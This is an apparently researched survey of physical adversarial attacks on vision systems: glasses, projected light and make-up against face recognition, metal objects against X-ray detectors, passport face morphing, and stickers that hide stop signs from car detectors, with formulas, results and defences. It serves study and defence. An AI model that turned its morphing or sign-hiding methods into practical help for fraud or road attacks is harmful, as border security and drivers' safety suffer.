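A less obvious approach is to wear something ordinary with a pattern designed to confuse the model. Sharif and colleagues used glasses. They printed the front of the frames on glossy photo paper, at a cost of about 22 cents, and stuck it onto a real pair. To find the pattern r for a target person, they solved

minimise over r: Σ loss(f(x + r), target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

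The sum runs over a set of photos x of the attacker, so the pattern has to work for more than one pose. The loss is small when the model f classifies the photo as the target with high confidence. TV (total variation) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur, and NPS (non-printability score) penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these penalties. In each round, the program also shifted and tilted the frames slightly, because glasses don't sit in exactly the same place each time. The calculation took up to about four and a half hours on a laptop and required full knowledge of the model.

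The results apply only loosely to a passport gate. Sharif and colleagues attacked two models, one trained to recognize ten people and the other 143. Such a model picks the most likely person from its list, so the glasses only had to make the target more likely than anyone else on it. A gate instead checks whether the live face is similar enough to one photo. When Sharif and colleagues required the model to be reasonably confident, which is closer to what a gate does, two of the six impersonations failed completely.

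In one of the more successful impersonations, a 41-year-old white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of his images, or 48% with the confidence requirement. An officer who sees the live image next to the passport photo should notice the mismatch. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, describes glasses that are more robust and less conspicuous.

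Nguyen and colleagues came closer to the conditions at a gate. They used a webcam and an ordinary projector to shine a pattern of light onto the attacker's face. They first matched points on the face between the camera's view and the projector's image, and measured how the projector's colours appeared on camera. A program then calculated a pattern that would make the attacker resemble the target. An attack succeeded if it reached a similarity threshold that only 0.01% of ordinary impostors would pass, which is stricter than the 0.1% Frontex asked for. The system compared the attacker with a photo of the target that had not been used to prepare the attack, as would usually happen with a stolen passport.

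In a test against a commercial face recognition system whose workings the researchers didn't know, 15 of 25 people managed to impersonate the comedian Rowan Atkinson with patterns projected onto their faces. The researchers prepared the patterns on an open-source model and relied on them to transfer to the commercial system. They filmed each person for about 30 seconds and counted an attempt as successful if a single image reached the threshold, so a gate that requires several images to match would be harder to fool. The attack failed when other light was too strong, when the projector was out of focus, or when the pattern covered so much of the face that the software couldn't find it.

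#### Hiding from a watchlist

The other accessories help mainly with avoiding recognition. In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) printed a rectangular sticker and put it on the front of a hat, which the wearer pulled down almost to the eyes. Their program simulated how paper bends around a forehead and adjusted the pattern to make the wearer look less like their own photo. The finished stickers seemed to show raised eyebrows, perhaps because eyebrows are important for recognising a face. They report similarity scores instead of success rates, because success depends on the operator's threshold. They put typical thresholds for the model they attacked between 0.328 and 0.823, and the sticker lowered the scores of nine out of ten people to about 0.2 or less. It had less effect on other models.

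A sticker on a hat looks odd, and many checkpoints ask people to take off hats and glasses. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, therefore used make-up in everyday colours. They calculated which parts of the face mattered most to a surrogate model and added digital make-up there, repeating this until the surrogate no longer recognised the person. A make-up artist then copied the result onto the real face. The participants walked along a corridor with two cameras linked to a different model, which recognised them in only 1.22% of the frames in which it found a face. With random make-up, it still recognised them in 33.73%, so most of the effect came from choosing where to put the make-up.

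This is probably the most realistic of these attacks, because it needs neither knowledge of the target model nor a suspicious object. But there are two reasons for caution. The system already performed poorly in the corridor, recognising people without make-up in only 47.57% of frames, and a gate takes much better pictures. The cameras also recorded ten frames a second, so someone in view for ten seconds would appear in 100 frames, and at the average rate the system would recognise them in about one. Whether that matters depends on how many recognised frames it takes to trigger an alarm.

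The table compares the main experiments. "Known" means that the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

| Attack | Goal | People | Model | Lighting and pose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed glasses (Sharif and colleagues) | Avoid recognition | 3 | Known | Windowless room, fixed distance, slight head movements | 80–100% of images |
| Printed glasses (Sharif and colleagues) | Impersonation | 3 | Known | Same | 16–100% of images; 0–100% with a confidence threshold |
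| Projected light (Nguyen and colleagues) | Avoid recognition | 10 | Two known, one unknown | Fixed lighting, natural head movements | 100% if known, 70% if unknown |
| Projected light (Nguyen and colleagues) | Impersonation | 10–25 per test | Two known, one unknown | Same | 78–93% if known, 60% if unknown |
| Hat sticker (Komkov and Petiushko) | Avoid recognition | 10 | Known | Even light, facing the camera; 4 people retested with other light and head tilts | Similarity of about 0.2 or less for 9 of 10 |
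| Make-up (Guetta and colleagues) | Avoid recognition | 20 | Unknown | Corridor with varied light and camera angles | Recognised in 1.22% of frames, against 47.57% without make-up |

Recent evidence is mixed on whether such attacks still work on newer models. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for bold stripes and chevrons that anybody could paint on their face, and tested three patterns on 20 people. In simulation, one chevron pattern cut the recognition rate of the model it was designed on to 3.7%, but two other models still recognised 83% and 71% of the same painted faces. The patterns worked well on older networks and unevenly on transformers, a newer design. The simulations also overestimated the effect on real faces. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, also concludes that flat accessories are less effective against commercial systems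 and that anti-spoofing checks can detect them.

Some devices stop the software from finding a face. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes infrared lights worn by the attacker, which people can't see but many cameras detect. In a test with one person, the software didn't detect a face in any frame. That would defeat a watchlist camera in a corridor, but at a gate the door would stay closed.

### What supervision prevents

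The way a border gate takes the picture rules out many physical attacks on face recognition. The traveller has to face the camera with nothing covering the face, which excludes adversarial hats and probably adversarial glasses. Lamps built into the gate can overpower light projected onto the face, and extra sensors can catch flat photos. The attacker also doesn't know the model, and can't adjust a failed pattern and try again an hour later without attracting attention. When Sharif and colleagues attacked Face++, a commercial online service, with digital pictures of glasses, all the impersonations worked, but they took an average of between 25 and 134 queries. A traveller couldn't make that many attempts at a border gate, although the number is very small for a website.

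Controlled conditions also help the attacker, because fixed light and a fixed pose make the picture more predictable. Most of the successful experiments took place in rooms with similar conditions. An attacker who could copy the gate's lighting at home would have a better chance than one who had to prepare for a sunny street, but would still be practicing on a different model from the one the gate uses.

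The officer's main advantage is that a pattern designed to fool a model doesn't fool a human. An impostor has to fool both, so Gilmer and colleagues expect a good prosthetic disguise rather than printed glasses, though borrowing the passport of someone similar may be easier still. But if each traveller takes 20 seconds at a gate, an officer supervising five gates, the average number, has a new pair of faces to compare every four seconds, and an officer supervising ten has one every two seconds. Nobody can compare faces carefully at that speed, so in practice the officer relies on the software to flag doubtful cases, which it won't do if the attack on it succeeds.

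#### The EU Entry/Exit System in 2026

Crowding makes this worse, as Europe found in 2026. The EU's Entry/Exit System records the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the EU when they cross its external border. In principle, this makes impersonation harder. Once the real passport holder has registered, an impostor has to match their fingerprints as well as their face, and make-up doesn't help with fingerprints. The first registration is weaker because there are no earlier fingerprints to compare.

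The checks have caused long queues. *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (Corry, 2026) reports that processing time rose from 20 to 90 seconds per passenger, with queues of 150 minutes in Prague. According to *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026), authorities said in August that they had to switch the system off when too many people arrived, so they could not collect biometrics from those passengers. An impostor who travelled at such a time would need to fool only the officer looking at the passport.

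The rules have since become stricter. Until 6 September, border authorities could suspend biometric collection for up to six hours (Corry, 2026, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*), but airports may no longer officially pause the checks (Pasola, *Entry/Exit System update*). The stricter rules don't provide more officers or space, and the port of Dover had not begun biometric checks for ferry passengers when the exemption ended (Rowland, 2026, *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today*). In October, airlines and airports proposed six changes to reduce delays, including simpler biometric checks and more registration before travel (Liang, 2026, *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*). Early registration would give officers more time at the border, but nobody would be supervising the camera if travellers registered at home.

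### X-ray screening of baggage

At a baggage scanner, the traveller can't touch the machine but can choose nearly everything it scans. The attacker's goal is also easier than at a passport gate, because the model only has to miss a prohibited item, no matter what it classifies the item as.

The patterns that work on cameras are useless here, because X-rays pass through paint and paper almost unaffected. The scanner records how much radiation each object absorbs, which depends on its material, thickness and shape. Objects also overlap in the image. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed an attack around these limits in *X-Adv*, a USENIX Security paper. They optimised the shapes of small metal objects instead of a surface pattern. To do this, they wrote a simulation of X-ray imaging through which a program could compute gradients, and used it with a surrogate detector. They then used reinforcement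 learning, a form of trial and error, to search for places in the bag where the objects would disrupt detection most. The objects also reduced detection when the researchers made them and tested them in a commercial X-ray machine.

The experiment shows that a physical attack on an X-ray model is possible, but not that a smuggler would get through. An attacker would need a surrogate model close enough to the airport's, and couldn't see the scanner's output to check whether the arrangement worked. Bags also shift in transit, which could spoil an attack that depends on position. The metal objects are designed to fool only the detector, so the person at the screen can still recognise the prohibited item or have the bag opened because the pieces of metal look odd.

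The protection a screener provides depends on how they work with the model. If they examine every image and the model only adds marks, they have a good chance of noticing what it missed, although they may look less carefully at unmarked bags. If the airport saves time by letting the model clear bags without a human seeing the images, the attacker only has to fool the model.

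## Passport photos that match two people

A border authority controls the camera, lamps and barriers at its gates, but the photo on a passport's chip is taken elsewhere. In many countries the applicant supplies it and can spend as long as he likes preparing it at home. An attacker who can influence that photo doesn't need a mask or make-up at the gate, because the passport will match his real face.

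*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) first described how to make a passport photo that matches two people. The paper begins with a criminal who wants to fly but can't use his own passport because the police are looking for him, so he calls a friend for help.

### How two people share a passport

A criminal needs a friend who is willing to share a passport and, ideally, looks a bit like him. They blend their photos into a morph, and the friend uses it to apply for a passport in his own name. If the clerk thinks the photo looks enough like the friend, the office issues a genuine passport, and the criminal travels on it under the friend's name. The digital signature on the chip remains valid because nobody has changed the photo since the authority issued the passport.

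Traditional morphing software marks matching landmarks on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes, and joins them into a mesh of triangles. It then moves each landmark to the average of its two positions, stretches the triangles to fit, and averages the colours. Where the faces don't line up well, this can leave blurred or doubled edges, often around the irises, nostrils and lips. The attacker can retouch these flaws, and printing and scanning the picture hides more of them. Newer methods use diffusion models, the kind of AI behind many image generators. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, a report on a workshop in May 2026, describes diffusion morphs as the hardest to detect.

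It takes little skill to blend two people's faces into a single photo, called a morph. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance for passport offices and border agencies, note that phone apps can make morphs and that some of the software is free. Morphs work best when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race.

A morphed photo is easy to submit in countries where applicants supply their own pictures. In the United States, an applicant can print a morph on photo paper and mail it to the passport office, which scans it (Ngan, 2024, *Updates on Face Morphing*). In 2020, *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems Equally as Landmark Based Morphs?* listed New Zealand, Estonia and Ireland as countries where people renewing a passport could upload their own digital photo.

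The officer at the gate protects much less against morphs than against printed glasses, because a morph resembles both people to a human as well as to a model. At the May 2026 workshop, the psychologist David Robertson presented a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of half-and-half morphs as photos of the fraudster. Telling people about morphs beforehand improved their performance by only 10%. According to Biometric Update, other studies have found that people who check faces professionally do no better.

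### Why one photo can match two faces

We can picture the list of numbers that a face-recognition model produces for each image as an arrow, or vector, in a space with many dimensions. A common measure of how alike two faces are is the cosine of the angle θ between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Worst-Case Morphs* (2021) works out where a morph's vector would have to lie to be most dangerous. The answer is halfway between the two people, where its similarity to each of them is

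cos(θ/2)

Suppose that two people have vectors a and b, each of length 1, at right angles to each other. Their similarity is 0, so neither could pass as the other. The sum a + b has length √2, and dividing by that gives a midpoint of length 1:

m = (a + b)/√2

Its similarity to the first person is

m · a = (a · a + b · a)/√2 = (1 + 0)/√2 ≈ 0.707

and the calculation for b is the same. If the gate accepts any score of at least 0.4 (an illustrative threshold), both people pass easily, though they look nothing like each other to the model.

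The blend can be uneven. With 60% of a and 40% of b, the similarities are about 0.83 and 0.55, and both still pass, so the friend can make the photo look more like himself to reassure the passport clerk. At 70% and 30%, the criminal's score drops to 0.39 and the gate doesn't open for him.

Real morphs fall short of this ideal. Ordinary software averages the pixels of two photos, which does not necessarily average the vectors the model computes from them. The gate also compares the morph with a new picture of the traveller. If that picture would score s against the photo used in the morph, and its differences from that photo are unrelated to the other person's face, its score against the ideal midpoint is 0.707 × s. When s is 0.7, the traveller scores 0.49 and passes. When s is 0.5, because he has aged or the light is poor, he scores 0.35 and fails, although 0.5 would have been enough if his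 passport had held the unmorphed photo.

A more sophisticated attacker could aim directly for the midpoint between the two people's vectors. Many different images produce the same vector, so *Worst-Case Morphs* considers pictures that look like only one person, such as the accomplice, but produce that midpoint vector. Making one involves computing gradients, as in other digital attacks, so the attacker needs the gate's model or a surrogate similar enough for the attack to transfer. Printing and scanning might also destroy the changes, though someone who can upload a file avoids that problem. Attackers have little reason to go to this trouble while ordinary blending works.

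#### Match rates

NIST measures how often it works. It counts a morph as successful only if both people match it, with the threshold set so that the system accepts 0.01% of ordinary impostors. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, presented these examples:

| Face-recognition algorithm | Genuine pairs it fails to match | Morphs that match both people |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercore | Under 1% | 24% |
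| A general-purpose algorithm | 1.2% | 39% |
| Tinkoff | 2.4% | 11% |
| One designed to resist morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% |

The rates are averages over NIST's test morphs. Real criminals probably have better chances, because they can choose a partner who looks like them, make dozens of blends, test them on a downloaded model and submit the best one.

Four years later, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported NIST's results for systems from five leading developers. The systems' ordinary error rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had improved little, if at all. Annalisa Franco, one of the three who wrote the 2014 paper, was slightly more hopeful at the same workshop. *Morphing Attack Potential* (2022) introduced the measure she used, which counts how many live pictures and how many recognition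 systems a morph can match. Her early results suggest that recognition systems are becoming more resistant while the attacks also improve. NIST's series is longer, so it deserves more weight for now.

Better recognition doesn't solve the problem. A better model gives higher scores to two photos of the same person, which raises s and the morph's score with it. It also gives lower scores to unrelated people, so the operator can lower the threshold without accepting more ordinary impostors, and a lower threshold is easier for the morph to pass.

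An operator could instead use the extra accuracy to set a stricter threshold. If genuine travellers always scored above 0.75, the gate could require 0.75 and reject even a perfect morph of two people whose vectors are at right angles. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) similarly argues that sufficiently good recognition would not be vulnerable. But a gate has to accept people whose photo may be ten years old, and the last row of the table shows that a strict threshold rejects more than one genuine pair in nine. The attacker can also choose an accomplice who looks like him. If their vectors have a similarity of 0.3 instead of 0, the midpoint scores about 0.81 against each, which is enough to pass. NIST hopes that morphing "may naturally go away" if developers learn to tell twins apart, which is far more than a gate ordinarily needs to do.

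### Detecting a morph

Detection software works in two ways. Single-image detection searches the suspect photo alone for traces of blending, as a passport office must do with a first application. Differential detection compares the suspect photo with one known to be real, such as the picture the gate has just taken.

Differential detectors usually build on face recognition. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) describes a simple method that blends the passport photo with the live picture and measures how the similarity changes. Blending should affect a morphed passport photo differently from an unmorphed one, because the morph also contains the features of someone other than the traveller. Another approach, demorphing, tries to reconstruct the accomplice's face from the same two images, which would also give the police a lead.

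NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation tests both kinds on images that the developers have never seen. It reports two error rates, which correspond to the ones for presentation attacks:

- The morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) is the share of morphs that the detector misses.
- The bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER) is the share of honest photos that it takes for morphs.

In July 2020, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they flagged 1% of genuine photos. Most of them flagged nearly all printed and scanned photos, whether morphed or genuine. By November 2022, on a set of high-quality handmade morphs, the best differential detector missed 36% at the same false-alarm rate, while the best single-image detector still missed 95%.

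In August 2025 NIST reported that single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs, with 1% false alarms, if they had trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, their accuracy could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors were steadier, at 72% to 90% across different software. In May 2026 Mei Ngan, who leads this work at NIST, still put the figure for a leading differential detector at about 72%.

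That result would be useful if morphs were common. If one passport in 100,000 contained a morph, the detector would raise about 1,400 false alarms for every morph it caught. NIST's public ranking now uses a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The leading differential detector of 2022 missed every morph when NIST limited it to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

#### What to do with an alarm

Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set a morph detector's threshold by how many alarms their staff can investigate. They suggest that a gate might skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants under supervision, which would reduce false alarms. Another option is to make the face matcher slightly less strict so that the two systems together don't turn away too many honest people, though this would let in a few more ordinary impostors. Ngan has also proposed running detectors silently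 at first and checking later whether the flagged photos really were morphs.

When a detector raises an alarm at the border, the guidance is to send the traveller to a second inspection. The officer looks for a scar, mole or ear shape that appears in only one of the two pictures, and takes a new, high-quality photo. Software then compares the passport photo, the gate's picture and the new photo. The two recent pictures should match each other best. If the new photo still scores much lower against the passport photo than photos of the same person usually do, and the passport is much less than ten years old, poor lighting at the gate is no longer a good explanation and a morph becomes more likely.

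Fingerprints can provide stronger evidence than the photo. Some passports store them on the chip, and officials often take them in person, so they belong to the friend who applied. A blended face doesn't help the criminal pass a fingerprint check. But the fingerprint checks in the EU's Entry/Exit System don't apply to someone travelling on an EU country's passport.

### Documented cases

In 2018 a member of a German activist group obtained a genuine German passport with a photo that blended her face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The activists publicised it themselves, and *Der Spiegel* reported it that September. Busch (2023), in *Morphing Attack Detection*, cites the case as evidence that the threat is real. The case shows that a passport office accepted a blended photo, but the activists were making a political point, and nobody seems to have crossed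 a border as Mogherini.

In September 2021 the Slovenian police reported finding more than 40 morphed passport photos in twelve months at Ljubljana airport. A criminal group was smuggling Albanian citizens to Canada, selling them a package that included a Slovenian passport and a route through Vienna and Warsaw. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) puts the price at €15,000 to €30,000. Several customers on one flight had already passed through automated gates when a Polish border guard caught one of them.

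In written answers published by NIST (2022), Matjaž Torkar, an officer at the airport's police station, said investigators confirmed the cases by identifying both the owners and the users of the passports. In two cases they also read the fingerprints on the chip, which matched the Slovenian owner's and helped them prosecute him. Torkar added that the group started with its customers and then looked for Slovenian citizens who resembled them. These cases are good evidence that the attack works against gates in use and that people will pay for it.

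The total number of cases is much less certain. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that European border inspectors have found over 1,000, but doesn't say who counted them. A survey by iMARS, an EU research project on morphing, suggests far fewer. About half of the 20 agencies that responded had never found a morph, and the rest had found between one and five, mostly by eye, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. A few agencies with many cases may explain some of the difference. In a poll at a 2020 NIST conference, 15% of respondents said that their country or organisation had detected more than 500 in five years, although several people may have been reporting the same cases. Nobody knows how many morphs get through, and ordinary police and border work uncovered the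 known ones.

Suspicion alone is weak evidence that a photo has been morphed. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Prince describes applications to an Australian visa app in which different travellers' faces seemed to be merged into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. Australia's Department of Home Affairs suspected AI morphing software but couldn't confirm it without the original pictures. The submitted pictures came from software that imitates an Android phone. Prince thinks the merging was arguably meant to help them pass the app's quality check as well as its face comparison.

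### Stopping morphs at the passport office

The most direct remedy is live enrolment, in which an official photographs the applicant at the passport office and the picture goes straight into the system. The applicant never holds the print or the file, so they cannot blend it with another person's photo. Attackers would instead have to send the applicant in disguise or bribe an insider. Live enrolment therefore replaces an attack done privately at a computer with one that supervision is good at stopping.

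Norway and Sweden already work this way. Germany changed its law in 2020, and Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks* describes two permitted options, a photo taken at the office or a digital one from a photographer. The new rules took effect in May 2025. Using a photographer saves people a journey but depends on the photographer's honesty and on a secure connection to the office. Unattended booths are also convenient, but they need presentation attack detection because someone could hold a tablet showing a morph up to the camera. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that the kiosks in German municipal offices have this detection.

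Where applicants still send in photos, the passport office can check them before issuing a passport. Renewals offer the best chance of catching a morph because the office already has photos of the applicant. It can compare the new photo with these using differential detection, or search its whole database with the new photo. A genuine photo should match the applicant's old ones very well, while a morph matches them less well. The search may also return the accomplice's photo if he has ever applied. Ngan and colleagues found this search promising for renewals but ineffective for new applicants who weren't in the database. For a first application, the office has only single-image detection, which is poor at recognising morphs made with unfamiliar software. But a false alarm is less disruptive here than at a border gate, since the office can ask the applicant to come in for a new photo.

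A check at the gate always has a live picture to work with, but by then the traveller has a genuine passport and a queue behind him. Its main advantage is that it covers passports from every country. Live enrolment protects only the passports a country issues after introducing it, so a German passport issued with a morph in April 2025 could remain valid until 2035. Germany's border gates also have to accept travellers from countries that take passport photos by post, however carefully Germany photographs its own citizens.

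## Physical attacks on cars in open traffic

Nobody controls a public road the way a border authority controls its gates, so anyone can put a sticker on a sign, put up a poster, shine a light across the street or walk along the pavement in a printed T-shirt without touching a car. People are also used to graffiti, so an odd pattern on a sign may not worry them.

Attackers have very little control over how a car's camera will see what they put on or near the road. They can't choose the car's distance, angle or speed, or the weather. A stop sign looks nine times as wide from 5 metres as from 45, and a car doing 30 miles an hour covers those 40 metres in three seconds. A pattern on the sign has to keep working all that time, or at least until the car is too close to stop.

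### One pattern for many views

The usual way to make such a pattern is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. It looks for the change that works best on average over many views:

maximise over x′: average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original object and x′ is the altered one. Each t is a possible view, with its own distance, rotation, lighting and camera noise, and t(x′) is the picture the camera would take. P is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen answer. The function d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. Maximising log P is the same as minimising the model's loss for the chosen answer, so the attacker minimises the average loss over all the views.

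A program can't try every view, so at each step it draws a random sample, which was 40 views in the experiments with three-dimensional objects. It calculates how a small change to the pattern would affect the average result across those views, adjusts the pattern, and draws new views. Athalye and colleagues used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a standard model would classify it as a rifle. The model did so in 82 of 100 photos taken from many angles, and classified it as a turtle in only two. They also coloured a baseball so that the model would classify it as an espresso, which worked in 59 of 100 photos.

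An attack pattern generally has to be more visible to work across a wider range of views. That range is very wide on a road, so attacks on signs use bold stickers instead of faint noise.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, adapted the idea to road signs. They solved

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

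The pictures xᵢ include real photos of the sign from different distances and angles, because simulated views can miss physical effects. The mask M keeps the change δ within certain areas of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern so that it lies flat on the sign in picture i. J is the loss of the model f for the wrong answer y* that the attacker wants. NPS is the same penalty for unprintable colours that was used to design the adversarial glasses. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the differences between that colour and every printable colour, so the result is zero if the printer can match the colour exactly.

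Eykholt and colleagues decided where to put the stickers by first letting the program alter the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few spots. They then placed the mask over those spots and shaped it to look like graffiti.

### The stop-sign dispute

The finished attack was a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. From 15 fixed positions 5 to 40 feet away, the model classified the sign as a speed limit of 45 every time. Eykholt and colleagues then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they checked. They had full knowledge of the model, a classifier for 17 kinds of sign that they had trained themselves.

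They had also cropped every picture by hand to show little except the sign, because the model was a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture. A car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in the street.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) thought that this difference undermined the result. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the experiment. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

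Lu and colleagues gave several reasons for this. A sign that is closely cropped and resized to a standard size looks much the same from near and far, so the test had removed most of the variation that the attack was meant to survive. The classifier also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which a sticker has to change just a few pixels. Detectors rarely place their boxes exactly around an object, so the pattern would have to work in many slightly different positions within the box. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that fooled a detector, though they did not claim that detectors were immune. They suspected that any pattern that did fool one would work only occasionally, from the right viewpoint.

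The reply came within months, first as a short *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) and then in full as *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so the attack had to keep all 1,805 boxes from detecting a stop sign. The program found the box with the highest probability of a stop sign, changed the pattern to lower that probability, and repeated these steps until no box reached the detection threshold. It also simulated the sign at many sizes and positions in the picture.

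This time the stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign hid it in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. The poster also transferred to Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

Lu and colleagues were right about the original signs, but the protection they saw in detectors lasted less than a year. The reply did not establish whether a car would fail to stop, because its tests covered distances only up to 30 feet (about 9 metres). A car travelling at 30 miles an hour needs about 15 metres to brake, so it should already be braking before it comes within that range.

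### From a missed frame to a missed stop

A success rate of 85% sounds as if the detector has no chance. But suppose the attacker needs it to miss the sign in 20 frames in a row, which is one second of video at 20 frames a second. If the frames were independent, the probability would be

0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039

or about 3.9%. In reality they are not independent. Two neighbouring frames show nearly the same sign, at nearly the same size and in the same light, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. Its failures also come together, for instance at a distance where the stickers blur. The true probability may be far above 3.9% over one stretch of road and close to zero over another, and an average over all frames can't show which.

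The number of frames in a row that an attack must fool also depends on the tracking software. Baidu's Apollo driving system stops tracking an object after missing it for 6 frames in a row, while one tracker from the research literature does so after 40. If we again treat the frames as independent, an attack that succeeds in 85% of frames has a 38% chance of causing 6 misses in a row but only a 0.15% chance of causing 40.

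In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed five altered signs, filmed them beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates, along with tracking, planning and braking software, and drove it towards the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. None of the attacks made the car run the sign at a speed at which it stopped for an ordinary one.

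One of these attacks had an average success rate of 71.2%. The rates at each distance, here for YOLO v2, explain how it could be so high and have no effect:

| Distance | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0–0.1% |

The average covers nine distance ranges. In the five beyond 20 metres, the detector never found the ordinary sign either, so the average includes misses that the attack did not cause. Between 10 and 20 metres, where a car at these speeds has to start braking, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack made a real difference only within 10 metres, after the car would have had to start braking.

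#### A better-designed attack

Wang and colleagues then used the same reasoning to improve the attacks. Earlier programs had treated every size of sign in the picture as equally likely. But a sign of width L at distance D has a width in the picture of

s = fL/D

where f is the camera's focal length. If the car drives at a steady speed, the sign takes twice as long to grow from 30 to 60 pixels as it does from 60 to 120. The number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so most of them show a small sign. Wang and colleagues sampled the sizes in these proportions. They also ignored distances too short for braking and those at which the detector couldn't see the sign anyway, so the program spent all its effort on the stretch that decides whether the car stops.

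With both changes, the share of runs in which the car failed to stop rose from zero to around 70% on average. In the attack on YOLO v5, the share was 10% at 25 miles an hour, 80% at 30 and 100% at 35. A faster car has to start braking further away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

The attackers had full knowledge of the detector, and the simulated car relied on its camera to detect the sign. Within those limits, the study supports both sides of the older dispute. The famous attacks would probably have had no effect on a moving car, but partly because their designers had not considered braking distance.

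Hiding a person may be easier. A T-shirt pattern from an earlier study made the simulated car hit a pedestrian in about 47% of runs even without the improvements, and 82% with them. Attackers seem unlikely to use it, though, because it endangers the person wearing the shirt.

### Tests on commercial cars

Car makers don't publish their models, so an outsider would normally prepare an attack on a surrogate model and hope it transfers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that such an attack fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving.

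Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), including members of the group behind the braking study, ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They chose the three published attacks that had transferred best and prepared each on two surrogate models, giving six altered versions of each sign. They drove towards each altered sign three times on the roof of an empty car park and counted the attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver.

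| Car and sign | Altered signs that worked | Does the car remember signs? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, while the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. The two successful signs fooled the same car on all three runs.

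The last column comes from a separate test. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars seem to store the sign's position until they have passed it.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Suppose that a car has m separate opportunities to notice a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability p. If we treat the opportunities as independent, then

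chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p at 50% and m at 5, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3% and the chance of making a fake one appear is about 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to measured rates, the success rate of one well-known hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

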